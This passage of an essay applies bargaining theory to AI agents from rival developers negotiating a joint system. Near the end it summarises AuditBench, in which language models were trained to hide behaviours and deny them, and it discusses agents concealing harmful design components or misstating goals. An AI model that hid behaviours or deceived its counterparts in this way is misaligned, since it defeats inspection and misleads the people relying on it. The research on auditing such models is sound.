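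Cheap computation would matter more if each round required expensive work. For example, B might have to run a long series of tests on every design A proposes, while A can change the design at little cost. Careful checking would then weaken B's bargaining position. B could save money by testing less, but it would know less about what it was accepting.

When the costs are exactly equal, the agents may reject offers before they settle. Binmore and colleagues add that these delays need not become negligible even when the time between offers does. Exactly equal costs would be rare between two human negotiators but might occur between two agents that use the same cloud service at its list price.

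An agent may also be unable to see whether the other is still paying to negotiate. *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) studies players who each decide in secret whether to pay a fixed cost to stay for the next round. If only one stops paying, the other gets the entire surplus. When the cost is small and the players are patient, every equilibrium in which they behave alike becomes a war of attrition, with each side paying in the hope that the other will give up first. A and B could end up in this situation if their developers can withdraw computing budgets without telling anyone. A payment log that both could read would remove the secrecy, though a developer might not want a rival to know when its budget runs out.

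### Trading early payments for late ones

Unequal patience hurts B when the agents divide a single payment, but it can help both when there are several payments. Suppose the joint plan pays 100 units now and 100 in ten years. A unit due in ten years is worth e^(−0.1), or 0.905, to A today, but only e^(−1), or 0.368, to B. Both agents do better if B gets 90 units now and A gets everything else than if they split each payment evenly.

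| Division | Value to A today | Value to B today |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of both payments | 95.2 | 68.4 |
| B gets 90 now, and A gets 10 now and 100 in ten years | 100.5 | 90.0 |

Both prefer the second division. B gives up 50 later units, worth 18.4 to it and 45.2 to A, for 40 more units now. Any immediate share for B between 68.4 and 95.2 units would make both better off than the even split.

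Bargaining need not lead to one of those payments. If impatience is the only pressure to agree and the ten years run from the date of the agreement, the share formula still gives A 91% of the bargaining power. B then gets about 17 units now and A gets the rest. That is more than the 12.4 that 9% of each payment would be worth to B, but much less than 90.

*Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) showed that two players who interact repeatedly can gain by trading payoffs over time whenever their discount factors differ. *On the feasible payoff set of two-player repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Fujishige, 2013) found that a longer horizon generally increases the possible gains. People also discovered these trades in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, a laboratory experiment with repeated games in which impatient players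 usually got the higher payoffs first. Even a small difference in patience reduced coordination failures, apparently because it suggested who should get the higher payoff first.

These gains can also give the agents a reason to delay agreement. Houba and Wen (2006), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences*, consider players who earn something while they disagree and can only agree on a permanent split. Suppose the plan yields 100 units a year and a provisional arrangement gives A and B 50 each until they settle. If they settle after ten years on 80 for A and 20 for B, A's income is worth as much to it as a steady 77 units a year, and B's as much as a steady 39. Those add up to 116, so no permanent split of 100 could give both agents as much. In Rubinstein's game, players earn nothing while they disagree, so some immediate agreement is always at least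 as good for both as a delayed one.

In Houba and Wen's model, such a delay can occur in the equilibrium that is worst for the less patient player. Their later paper, *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (2007), again finds that immediate agreement may be inefficient when time preferences differ. The obvious remedy is a contract whose split changes over time. A and B could then settle everything today by agreeing to take 50 units each for ten years, after which A would take 80 and B would take 20.

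Such a contract depends on B honouring it. When the second 100 units arrive in B's account in year ten, B has already had its 90 and must hand over everything it has just received. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many of these trades cannot be sustained in any equilibrium, however patient the players are, because each player must still want to continue at every later date.

Let s be the chance that B pays what it owes in year ten. The even split is worth 50 + 45.2s to A, because it also requires B to hand over half of the later payment. Giving B 90 now is worth 10 + 90.5s to A. A should therefore prefer the trade only if s is above about 88%, which corresponds to a default risk below roughly 1.2% a year. A may well be unable to find out which model will be acting for B's developer in ten years, let alone test it.

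B's impatience also makes the promise harder to enforce. Suppose A can punish a default only by ending a relationship worth V units a year to B. At B's discount rate, an endless stream of V is worth 10V, so the threat of losing it deters B from keeping the 100 only if V is above ten units a year. One unit a year would be enough if A had to keep the promise, because A cares more about the future. B can't deposit its 90 units with a third party as security, because it made the trade to have them now. It would have to pledge something else, or the customer who makes the second payment could agree at the start to pay A directly.

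Building one joint system does not automatically solve this. Suppose the system maximises the sum of what the two developers' payoffs are worth today. It will plan to give the second payment to A, since a unit in year ten counts as 0.905 if A's developer gets it and 0.368 if B's does. But if it recalculates the sum in year ten, a unit counts the same for either developer, so the sum no longer favours paying A. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) describes the general problem that when members discount differently, efficient joint preferences must either change over time or follow one member alone.

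*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that such a system needs rewards that depend on its history as well as its current situation. In the example, the system would have to keep a record that B's developer had already received its 90 units. The two developers would then have to protect that record for ten years, even though by the end B's developer would gain 50 units if the system lost the record and split the second payment evenly.

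## Bargaining over a joint plan instead of a divisible sum

A and B have so far divided payments, which they could usually split as finely as they liked. Agents that build something together often have to choose between a few whole designs. Suppose their joint system can run on A's cluster, on B's cluster or on both. The developer that hosts the system gains more by seeing how customers use it. Using both clusters treats the developers equally but wastes capacity on moving data back and forth. If the agents fail to agree, both get nothing.

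| Plan | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-hosted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| B-hosted | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Shared | 35 | 35 | 70 |

None of these plans is both fair and efficient. The shared plan yields 30 fewer units in total than either hosted plan, and each hosted plan gives one agent four times as much as the other. Nash's rule doesn't help if the agents can choose only the plans in the table. The product of the payoffs is 1,600 for either hosted plan and 1,225 for the shared one, so the rule eliminates the only even plan and leaves the two hosted plans tied.

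The agents can solve this by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two hosted plans. Each then expects 50 units, compared with 35 under the shared plan. Even B, which is cautious and values n units at √n, prefers the toss, because an equal chance of 80 or 20 units is worth as much to it as a certain 45.

The agents can also choose the A-hosted plan and have A pay B 30 units, which guarantees each of them 50. Such a side payment has another advantage over a coin flip when the plans differ in total value. If the A-hosted plan gave A 120 units instead of 80, the agents could always choose it and share the 140 units, whereas a fair coin would pick the less valuable B-hosted plan half the time.

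Both remedies depend on the agents keeping their word. If the coin picks the A-hosted plan, B gets 20 units and would like to toss again. If A hosts the system first and pays later, B faces the same problem as with the promise to pay next year.

### Why several plans can be equilibria

Without money or lotteries, alternating offers no longer lead to a unique agreement. Suppose each rejection carries a 10% risk of breakdown and both agents expect to settle on the A-hosted plan whatever happens. B gains nothing by refusing it, because B would get at best the same 20 units a round later. A would reject an offer of the shared plan, because it prefers a 90% chance of 80 units to a certain 35. The A-hosted plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and so is the B-hosted plan. The shared plan is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects 35 units in the next round will not accept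 20 now. All three remain equilibria even if each rejection carries a 40% risk of breakdown.

Money causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because it has a smallest unit. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, showed that any efficient division can be an equilibrium if rounds are short enough. Suppose both agents expect A to get 60 units and B 40 in every round, and waiting a round reduces a payoff's value by 0.1%. B's 40 units in the next round are worth 39.96 now. If the agents can divide units at will, A can ask for 60.03 and B should accept the remaining 39.97, so the expected division is not an equilibrium. If they can only trade whole units, A would have to ask for at least 61, and B would refuse because 39 is less than 39.96. Rubinstein's argument then no longer rules out the expected division.

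The general proof of uniqueness fails at this step too. It relies on the proposer offering exactly what the responder could get by waiting, but with a smallest unit g the proposer may have to round that amount up. Van Damme and colleagues use the rounded amounts to show that the most and the least a proposer can get in equilibrium differ by less than g/(1 − b). With whole units, the limit is 10 units at b = 0.9, but 100 units at b = 0.99, which excludes nothing. As g shrinks towards zero, the gap closes and the equilibrium division approaches Rubinstein's.

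Faster bargaining makes the problem worse, because it reduces the loss from each rejection without making the units smaller. For two risk-neutral players who discount at 10% a year, the table gives the largest sum for which the paper's condition makes every division in whole cents an equilibrium.

| Time between offers | Largest sum |
|---|---|
| One day | $36.50 |
| One hour | $876 |
| One minute | $52,576 |
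| One second | about $3.2 million |

If two agents exchanged ten offers a second, the limit would rise to more than $30 million. A server is a much larger unit than a cent, and at one offer a minute the condition holds for any stock of up to about five million indivisible items, far more than most developers would have to divide.

Van Damme and colleagues prove that short rounds also allow equilibria in which the agents reject offers for a while before they settle. In the example with three plans and a 10% risk, both agents can insist for five rounds on hosting the system and then accept the shared plan. Neither gives way sooner, because each expects that if it did, the other would hold out for its own hosted plan and get it. Five rounds of risk reduce the expected value of the shared plan from 35 units to 20.7 for each agent, barely more than the 20 it could have had by giving in at once.

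The paper describes Rubinstein's model as unbalanced because it includes a tiny loss from waiting but leaves out an equally tiny limit on how finely money can be divided. The paper also concedes that real bargainers would presumably ignore both. That seems right for people arguing over cents, but no developer would ignore the difference between hosting a system and not hosting it.

A limit on the number of offers would again favour whoever makes the last one, so the outcome would be predictable but not fair. If B makes the last offer, the agents settle on the B-hosted plan. In Rubinstein's divisible game, the advantage of making the last offer fades as more offers are allowed, but if the smallest unit of division is large enough, the advantage remains however many offers are allowed.

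Letting the agents bargain over the odds of a lottery works better. At a 10% breakdown risk, A would propose a lottery that selects the A-hosted plan with about 54% probability. This would give A an expected 52.6 units, as in the original game, and B would accept at once. The agents must be able to set the odds precisely and trust whoever runs the lottery.

### Sharing the work of a joint plan

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) presents a theory, centred on lotteries, of negotiation between software agents from separate designers. The agents have no money to pay each other. An agent's goal is a set of world states, any of which satisfies it completely. A's goal might include every state in which the new system answers within a second, and B's every state in which customer data stays on B's cluster. A joint plan changes the state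 of the world and gives each agent a role that takes a known amount of work. The agents don't need a common purpose. They look for a state that satisfies both goals, then negotiate over who does which part of the work.

An agent's gain is the cost of reaching its goal alone minus the expected cost of its role in the joint plan. In one example, the agents can reach one suitable state through roles that cost 6 and 3, and another through two roles that cost 5 each. If they toss a coin for the roles that cost 6 and 3, each agent's expected cost is 4.5, so both prefer the coin toss to the equal roles. This relies on the theory's assumption that a role costs the same whichever agent performs it, which would often be false for developers with different hardware.

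A deal of this kind is mutually acceptable only if the combined cost of the roles is no more than the combined cost of the agents acting alone. The lower-cost role must also cost no more than the lower of the two stand-alone costs, because no lottery can bring an agent's expected cost below that of the lower-cost role.

Sometimes the agents interfere with each other, and achieving both goals costs more than the agents would have spent alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein then measure an agent's gain as the worth of its goal, meaning the highest cost it would accept to achieve it, minus the cost of its role. Suppose A's goal is worth 3, B's is worth 6, and the joint plan has roles that cost 2 and 6. The combined worth exceeds the combined cost by 1, and a protocol that maximises the product of the gains gives each agent half. A takes the role that costs 2 with a probability of 7/8, so its expected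 cost is 2.5 and B's is 5.5. B's expected cost is more than twice A's because B values its goal more, which gives B a reason to understate that value.

The theory covers any protocol, whatever its sequence of offers, in which both agents follow the same rules and the recommended strategy leads to the deal with the largest product of their gains. It also requires that neither agent can do better by departing from that strategy while the other follows it. If several deals tie, the agents take the one with the largest sum of gains, and choose at random if a tie remains. The Unified Negotiation Protocol extends this approach to agents with conflicting goals, using two kinds of deal.

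In a semi-cooperative deal, the agents do the work that helps both and then toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete. Suppose two agents want to move the same block to different places, but both also want to reverse a stack of blocks. Each goal is worth 10 and would cost an agent 10 to achieve alone, so tossing the coin immediately gives each an expected gain of zero. If they first reverse the stack together at a cost of 2 each and then toss the coin, the winner spends another 2 to finish. The winner gains 6 and the loser loses 2, so each agent's expected gain is 2.

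Agents may prefer such a gamble even when they could achieve both goals. In another example, a plan that achieves both goals gives each agent an expected gain of 2. If the agents cooperate only on the part their goals have in common, then toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete, each has an expected gain of 4. The expected gain is higher because they avoid the large amount of work needed to make the two goals compatible, though one agent does not achieve its goal.

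The other kind, a multi-plan deal, requires the agents to cooperate after the toss as well. Suppose a goal is worth 10 to each agent and costs 8 to achieve alone, but only 2 each if they work together. If they toss a coin and the winner works alone, each agent's expected gain is 1. If the loser must help, the winner gains 8 and the loser loses 2, so the expected gain is 3. Each agent would gain only 2 if it were alone in the world, so both can expect to benefit from having met, even though their goals conflict. But the loser has to work for a goal it does not share. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents keep public commitments and that someone can monitor and, if necessary, enforce them. These are strong assumptions to make about two competing developers.

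De Jonge and Zhang's *Strategic negotiations for extensive-form games* (2020) applies a similar idea to games with many successive moves, where players can negotiate over later moves. A might agree to build a component this month if B agrees to test it next month. Their algorithm works for any non-zero-sum game whose rules can be written in a formal language called Game Description Language. In their experiments, it did far better than players that did not negotiate and came close to the best results their theory allows. As with the multi-plan deal, an agent that moves first needs to know that the other will make its promised move.

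### Misstated goals

In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory, agents with private goals state them before bargaining, and an agent can gain by lying. Suppose A and B would each spend 8 to reach their goals alone, and a joint plan with roles that cost 2 and 6 achieves both. Honest agents toss a coin for the roles and gain 4 each on average. But A can claim to have an easier goal, which it could achieve alone for 2. It then appears unwilling to take any role that costs more than 2, so B has to take the one that costs 6. A really gains 6 and B gains 2.

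A still gets what it wanted, because the only state that satisfies both B's goal and A's pretended one also satisfies A's real goal. The lie works because actions have side effects. When agents are only dividing up separate errands, an agent that hides one has to run it itself. In the design of a joint system, B might insist on a security component that A needs just as much, and A could pretend not to care and let B pay for it. A would need to know B's requirements well, because B might otherwise agree to leave the component out.

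An agent can gain by lying even when the agents' goals have nothing in common. In one example, honest agents would toss a fair coin to decide whose goal to carry out together, and each would have an expected gain of 2. One agent instead falsely claims that a second outcome, which it could reach alone with less effort than its real goal, would satisfy it equally well. If it wins the toss, the agents still carry out its real goal, because that takes less effort for both than the invented outcome. But the lie makes its gain from winning look smaller, and the protocol compensates by raising its chance of winning to four in seven. Its expected gain rises to about 2.6, while the honest agent's falls to 1.4.

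Zlotkin and Rosenschein also consider agents that know each other's goals but not how much those goals are worth. Suppose A and B each value their goals at 7 but would incur a cost of 8 to reach them alone, and a joint plan with roles that cost 3 and 7 achieves both agents' goals. The paper's strict mechanism ends the talks if both agents state a worth below their stand-alone cost, so honest agents would lose a deal that gives each of them a gain of 2. The tolerant mechanism lets them continue. But if A expects B to state its true worth of 7, A does best to state 3, which leaves B with the role that costs 7 and raises A's gain from 2 to 4. If both state 3, they get no deal.

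The paper claims in its conclusion to offer a mechanism that makes honesty about worth the best policy. Its analysis contradicts this, because in most cases it recommends stating the lowest worth that still permits a deal. Agents that follow this advice often reach an efficient agreement anyway, so a protocol can work tolerably well without making agents honest. The same difficulty arises in many other settings where agents bargain over private values.

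### Finding the plan while bargaining

Agents may have to search for a good plan before they can agree on one. A design with 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million versions, and the best answer to one choice may depend on the others. *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) proposes a protocol that explores only some of these versions. It arranges the choices as a tree, and in each round each agent privately picks the branch that could still lead to the outcome it likes best. Once both agents have picked the same branch, even in different rounds, the protocol opens the next choice beneath it. When the agents have agreed on at least one complete plan, they look for changes that would help one without hurting the other. They never have to state their preferences, but each must be able to judge which complete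 plan it prefers.

Judging a plan may take a lot of computation. *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002) describes two delivery companies that could save mileage by pooling their trucks. The best routes are too hard to compute exactly, so each company's agent improves its solutions step by step until a deadline. In every round, an agent can spend one step on its own routes, on the other company's or on the joint plan, and the other agent cannot see which it chose. One agent may then offer the other a fixed payment for taking part in the joint plan. If they do not agree by the deadline, each company uses the best routes it has found for itself.

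In equilibrium, neither agent makes an offer before the deadline, except in some cases where further computation would no longer improve a solution. Waiting carries no penalty in this model and gives both agents time to improve their solutions, while an early offer would reveal something about what the proposer has found. The exchange of offers and counteroffers therefore reduces to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at the deadline.

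Suppose A makes that offer, and both agents can predict how much each step of computation will help. By the deadline, A could develop a joint plan worth 100 units or an independent plan worth 40, and B could develop an independent plan worth 30. B works only on its own plan, because only a better fallback will make A offer it more. A works only on the joint plan, offers B 30 and keeps 70. B accepts but gains nothing from cooperating, and its own plan only determined how much A offered.

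The agents may fail to agree if computation has uncertain results. Suppose B's own plan has an 80% chance of being worth 20 and a 20% chance of being worth 40, and A cannot tell which. B is certain to accept an offer of 40, which leaves A with 60. An offer of 20 leaves A with 80 if B accepts, so A gets 64 on average even if it has no plan of its own to fall back on. A should therefore offer 20, but one time in five B will refuse, and the agents will abandon a joint plan worth far more than B's own. A could use some of its computation to estimate the value of B's plan, but it would then have less for the joint plan.

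When the agents have different deadlines, they wait until the earlier one. The agent with more time does not necessarily have the advantage, because the outcome also depends on which agent can make an offer at that point. The result is the same when each agent knows only the probabilities of the other's possible deadlines.

The prediction of immediate agreement therefore depends on the agents already knowing what they are bargaining over. If they have to find out, the first offer may come late even if no agent is stubborn. A risk that the talks could collapse at any time would give them a reason to settle sooner, but Larson and Sandholm's model omits this risk.

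In this model, the fixed payment also means that B needs to know only the value of its own fallback. B receives the same payment whatever the joint routes turn out to be worth, so only A loses money if the plan contains a mistake. For A and B's joint system, a fixed payment would protect B from an overestimate of the system's revenue, but not from a component that leaks its customers' data.

An agent that waits for the deadline must also keep track of time, which the GPT-5.1 agents in Sehgal and colleagues' experiment did badly. A developer whose agent held its only offer until the last moment would risk losing the joint plan.

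## Proposals the responder sees only imperfectly

In the bargaining models so far, B could always tell how much an offer would give it. If the offer is a design for a joint system, B may have to judge it from a test run or a partial reading of the code. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) showed that B must then refuse some offers, even if both agents are rational, know each other's preferences and always deliver what they agreed. Many of the paper's examples come from politics, such as a state that builds on a contested island while a rival tries to work out whether the buildings are military. An agent that proposes a design is in a similar position to that state, because the plan contains what the agent takes for itself, but the other agent may not find it.

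### One offer and a noisy signal

In the simplest version, A makes a single offer, and if B refuses it, both get nothing. A's claim x is the number of units A actually gets if B accepts, and B gets 100 − x. A can claim more than 100, which leaves B with a loss. For example, the design that leaked B's customer data left B with −50 units. Wolitzky assumes that A gains whatever B loses, so A's claim would be 150.

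B sees only a signal s, which is x plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed with mean zero, a high signal is evidence of a high claim, but any claim can produce any signal.

If B accepted whatever signal it saw, A would claim as much as it could, perhaps 200 units, and B would do better to refuse. So B cannot always accept in equilibrium. A also cannot always claim a moderate amount, such as 60. In equilibrium B knows A's strategy, so it would know that accepting brings it 40 units. Even if the signal showed a claim of 130, B would attribute the difference to noise and accept. Since B would accept whatever the signal showed, A would raise its claim. The same is true of any fixed claim below 100, and B would refuse any claim it knew to be above 100.

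The only remaining possibility is that A claims exactly 100. B then gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses, so it loses nothing by basing its choice on the signal. A can't avoid this outcome by varying its claim at random, because B could then learn about the claim from the signal and would accept only signals below some cutoff. Given any cutoff, a single claim is best for A, so A would stop varying it.

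B's cutoff, s*, has to make 100 the best claim for A. If A claims one unit more, it gains that unit whenever B accepts, but it loses about 100 units whenever the increase causes B to refuse. These effects balance when

Φ(z) = (100/θ) × φ(z), with z = (s* − 100)/θ.

Here θ is the standard deviation of the noise, in units, Φ(z) is the chance that B accepts, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. With θ = 10, the cutoff is about 117. A expects 95.5 units from claiming 100 and 95.4 from claiming 99 or 101.

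| Standard deviation of the noise | B's cutoff | Chance that B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 70 | 38% |
| 50 units | 126 | 70% |
| 20 units | 125 | 90% |
| 10 units | 117 | 95% |
| 1 unit | 103 | 99.7% |

The 38% is Wolitzky's figure, and the other entries come from solving his equation. Suppose B tested two designs, one that split the surplus evenly and one that gave A everything. If the noise had a standard deviation of 100 units, the even design would look worse more than a third of the time. At 10 units, this would almost never happen.

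The problem arises because A cannot show B which claim it chose. Wolitzky points out that none of Fearon's 1995 explanations of war seems to apply here, since neither agent has private information about its circumstances and both keep their agreements. More noise always hurts A in this game, whereas a proposer that doesn't know the responder's lowest acceptable price can gain or lose from greater uncertainty. B gets nothing however clear the offer is, but A would gain about 57 units if it could reduce the noise from 100 units to 10, so A has the stronger reason to pay for B's inspection.

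These acceptance rates are the best case, because there are always other equilibria, in which A claims more than 100 and B refuses whatever it sees. Wolitzky selects the equilibrium with the most agreement, partly because it approaches the standard prediction of certain acceptance as the noise disappears. The same equilibrium emerges if B cares slightly about the signal itself, as a regulator might care about a factory's emissions in its first month. But he grants that other small changes to the model favour other outcomes. For example, if B's payoff includes a random element of taste, then in the only equilibrium without randomised claims, A claims as much as it can and B accepts only if it happens to like the plan enough to make up for that.

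### Assurances, payments and paid inspection

A might try to reassure B by announcing that it has claimed only 60 units. If this made B more willing to accept, an agent that had claimed 150 would make the same announcement, so B would learn nothing from it. Wolitzky proved that messages of any kind leave his result unchanged if sending them doesn't directly affect payoffs. Both agents would be better off if A could claim 99 and prove it, because B would then accept for certain. Without proof, lowering the claim from 100 to 99 raises the chance of acceptance by only about 0.9 percentage points when the noise is 10 units, which is worth less to A than the unit it gives up.

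A cash payment that B can see helps if it is large enough. If A could take at most 200 units through the design, it can take all 200 and pay B 100. B then knows that it will at least break even, so it accepts whatever the signal, and A keeps 100. If A can pay only 60, the design could still leave B at −40, and the problem returns. For a joint system, the payment would have to cover the worst damage that the design could hide, and the developers may not know how large that is. A data leak may also harm B much more than it benefits A. If so, a payment that lets A include the leak would waste part of the surplus.

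So far B has received its signal for free, but testing a design takes money and computation. In *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, Ravid (2020) studied a buyer whose attention costs more the more uncertainty it removes. The buyer and seller never agree if attention is expensive, but if it is cheap they trade and the buyer makes a profit. These results come from a model in which the quality of the good varies and the seller knows it.

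The problem is worse if examining a proposal takes some minimum effort. If A's claim is predictable, B has nothing to learn and won't make the effort to look. But if B never looks, A will claim as much as it can, so B refuses. Wolitzky showed that the agents then never agree, given the kinds of noise he assumes. He notes that Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini constructed an equilibrium with some agreement, using a different kind of test and a proposer that varies its claim. B's developer could also avoid the problem by committing to test every proposal, even when B is confident of the result.

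### When B can make a counteroffer

Wolitzky also applied imperfect observation to alternating offers. Let xA and xB be the fractions of the surplus that the agents claim when they propose, and let pA and pB be the chances that the other agent refuses those claims. As before, each round of waiting multiplies payoffs by b. Four conditions determine the equilibrium:

1 − xA = b(1 − pB)xB + b²pB(1 − xA) (B is indifferent between accepting and refusing)

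1 − xB = b(1 − pA)xA + b²pA(1 − xB) (A is indifferent between accepting and refusing)

1 − pA = kA(xA − b(1 − xB)) (A cannot gain by changing its claim)

1 − pB = kB(xB − b(1 − xA)) (B cannot gain by changing its claim)

The right-hand side of the first condition is what B expects to get if it refuses. In the next round B claims xB, and A accepts with probability 1 − pB. If A refuses, B waits another round and is again responding to a proposal from A. When neither agent ever refuses, the first two conditions are the ones from Rubinstein's game. In the other two conditions, kA is the rate at which B's chance of accepting falls as A claims more, and kB is the same rate for B's claims.

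These conditions describe agents that use the same claims and cutoffs in every round. If the agents can react to what happened in earlier rounds, there are many more equilibria. In one, the agents play the one-offer game in the first round and never agree after a refusal, which gives A almost everything when the noise is small. In another, B refuses the first offer whatever it is and gets almost everything in the second round.

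Wolitzky reports that the agents accept fewer than 10% of offers when b is 0.9 and the noise is 100 units for both. Solving his conditions gives a rate of 9.0%. A claims 76.5 units when it proposes, but on average A gets only 26 units and B gets 23, so the agents lose half of the surplus. They would lose nothing if they could see the offers perfectly.

The chance to make a counteroffer reduces the acceptance rate from 38% to 9% because A has less to lose from a refusal. With a single offer, A loses 100 units if B refuses. When B can counter, A loses only 55, because it can still expect 21 units from further bargaining. A would therefore claim more unless raising its claim reduced B's chance of accepting by a larger proportion. On a bell curve, the same increase in the claim reduces a small probability by a larger proportion than a large one, so B has to accept rarely. B accepts only if its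 signal is below about −58, which, taken at face value, would mean that A was giving B 158 of the 100 units.

The next table also comes from solving Wolitzky's conditions. Making rounds a hundred times shorter, with the same loss per hour, raises b from 0.9 to roughly 0.999.

| Noise | Protocol | Offers accepted | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | One offer | 38% | 62% |
| 100 units | Alternating offers, b = 0.9 | 9.0% | 50% |
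| 100 units | Alternating offers, b = 0.999 | 0.2% | 32% |
| 10 units | One offer | 95% | 5% |
| 10 units | Alternating offers, b = 0.9 | 60% | 6% |
| 10 units | Alternating offers, b = 0.999 | 2.3% | 4% |

Faster rounds reduce the loss surprisingly little. When the noise is 100 units and b is 0.999, the agents go through about 465 offers on average and still lose a third of the surplus. At b = 0.999999 they lose a fifth. With normal noise, the loss does approach zero as rounds get faster, but very slowly. Clearer offers help more. At b = 0.9, making the offers ten times clearer reduces the loss from 50% to 6%.

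These calculations also assume that B gets a new, independent and equally accurate signal in every round, which makes fast bargaining look better than it is. An agent that inspects a design for a second will usually learn less than one that inspects it for two minutes. If B's evidence accumulates like a series of independent measurements, cutting the inspection time to a hundredth makes the noise ten times as large. With noise of 1,000 units at b = 0.999, the agents would practically never agree. The exact percentages depend on B occasionally seeing a signal that indicates a value above the whole surplus, and real tests may rarely produce one.

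### The advantage of reading badly

In Wolitzky's alternating-offers game, an agent does better when the other side can read its offers clearly, and when it reads the other side's offers poorly. A simpler game shows why. Suppose both agents read offers perfectly, but half of B's offers get lost while all of A's arrive. At b = 0.9, A can claim 76 units, compared with 53 if every offer arrived, because B knows that its counteroffer may never reach A. Noise in B's offers has a similar effect, since A will often refuse an offer it can't read.

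Wolitzky's example is a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive. Its partners get clear contracts from the lawyers but know the chief executive won't study what they send back. An AI developer could create the same asymmetry on purpose by publishing complete documentation for its own designs and giving its agent hardly any budget for examining the other side's.

Suppose each agent can read the other's offers either poorly, with noise of 100 units, or well, with noise of 50. Wolitzky does not work out this case, but his conditions give the following payoffs when A proposes first and b is 0.9.

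| | A reads poorly | A reads well |
|---|---|---|
| B reads poorly | A 26, B 23 | A 2, B 61 |
| B reads well | A 68, B 2 | A 38, B 34 |

Whatever A does, B gets more by reading poorly. The same is true for A, so both choose to read poorly and lose half the surplus, although both would be better off if they read well. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reading well in secret would not help B either, because in equilibrium B already knows how much A claims.

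The advantage depends on A knowing that B reads poorly. B's developer might find that hard to prove, since it could secretly give B better tools. Careful reading may also catch A's mistakes, a benefit that this model leaves out. Still, developers that want their agents to inspect each other's designs probably shouldn't let each side decide how much to inspect. They could instead agree on a common set of tests before the bargaining starts.

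### Agents that deal with each other repeatedly

A and B may work together for years, with A proposing a new plan each month. B could then try to deter excessive claims by threatening to stop cooperating. Wolitzky found that the threat's effectiveness depends on whether A can see B's signals.

Suppose both agents see the signals. A claims 50 units each month, and B accepts if the signal is below an agreed line. If the signal is above the line, B refuses, and there is some chance that cooperation ends for good. B has to refuse even though it would rather accept. It knows that A has almost certainly claimed only 50 and that a high signal is probably noise, so by refusing it gives up 50 units. But if B accepts, A can see that B ignored the line, and cooperation ends. Wolitzky compares such rules to the trip wires that Schelling thought essential to deterrence.

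With noise of 10 units and a discount factor of 0.99 per month, the agents could set the threshold at 75. Noise alone would push the signal above it in about 0.6% of months, and an 11% chance of permanent breakdown after each refusal would be enough to keep A's claim at 50. By this calculation from Wolitzky's model, the arrangement is worth a steady 46.5 units a month to each agent. In the one-offer game with the same noise, B gets nothing. Wolitzky proved that if the agents are patient enough and very high signals are strong enough evidence, they can get as close as they like to any division that loses nothing.

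If only B sees the signal, the threat no longer works. A cannot tell whether B should have refused, so B accepts every plan that leaves it better off. A then raises its claim until it takes all 100 units. Patient agents can still make refusals rare, but B gains nothing from the relationship. The proof covers strategies that depend only on what both agents have seen and on B's latest signal. Wolitzky leaves open whether more complicated strategies could protect B. He doubts that the simplest candidates are realistic, because they fail once B cares even slightly about the signal itself.

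Deterrence also cannot last forever if refusals are irreversible. Wolitzky showed that the chance that the agents are still cooperating then falls towards zero over time, whether or not A sees the signals. If it did not, it would eventually be almost certain that B would never refuse again. Because any signal can follow any claim, this would remain nearly true even if A began to claim as much as it could, so A would do so. In a version of the monthly example with irreversible refusals, the agents have an even chance of still cooperating after about 900 months. If they agreed on a new plan every minute instead, they would reach that point after 15 hours.

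### What the noise would be in an AI plan

An agent that openly claimed 120 of 100 units would be easy to catch. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a message format for alternating offers in which the agents' claimed shares of each issue cannot add up to more than the whole. But the format covers only stated shares, so A could state that it takes 50 units and still take more through a component of the design. Wolitzky's result depends on A being able to take more than 100 units this way, because otherwise accepting could never hurt B.

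Part of the noise would come from the gap between what a contract requires and what the agents meant by it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns commitments that AI agents cannot break, gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. The paper suggests that AI assistants could show the parties such a trip before they sign, which would reduce the noise from failures that somebody thinks to look for.

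Wolitzky considers a related case in which a court will later interpret the contract in a way that neither side can fully predict. His results still hold if B's own reading of the contract reveals nothing about the court's decision beyond what A's intended meaning would reveal. For a joint system, the system's behaviour after launch would correspond to the court's interpretation. If B can predict that behaviour better than A can, B has private information and the problem is different.

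Inspection can reduce the noise, but how much varies greatly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which gave the model many varied texts to continue. With that tool, it found 87% of the behaviours in some models that had learned them from documents. But the tool helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all if those models also had the stronger training against confession. Access to a model's internal workings was less useful overall than the best tools that only exchanged text with it.

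The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. Much stronger models now exist, but a developer could also use them to hide things better. In Wolitzky's one-offer game, A would have no reason to hide things better, because B refuses more often when it knows that A's offers are hard to read. A might still try if B underestimated how much A could hide.

An inspection's miss rate may matter less than whether it raises false alarms. Suppose A offers an honest even split but could add a hidden component that brings it more units at B's expense. B's inspection finds the component 58% of the time and never finds one that isn't there, so B can accept every plan that passes. A gets 50 units for certain if it is honest. Because B would catch it more than half the time, A would cheat only if the component brought it more than 69 extra units. A and B can therefore agree on the first offer even though the inspection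 misses 42% of hidden components.

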